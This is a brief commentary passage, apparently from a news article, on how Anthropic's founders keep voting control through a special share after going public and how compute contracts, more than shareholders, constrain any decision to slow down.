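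Going public needn't give shareholders the power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. Mint reports that the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and that any four of them can decide an ordinary question. The founders do have money at stake, since each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering and their pledges to give away 80 per cent of their holdings aren't binding. But new investors can't outvote them, so Amodei won't be able to say that shareholders made him keep scaling. The contracts for computing power, which Anthropic signed by choice, limit him more.
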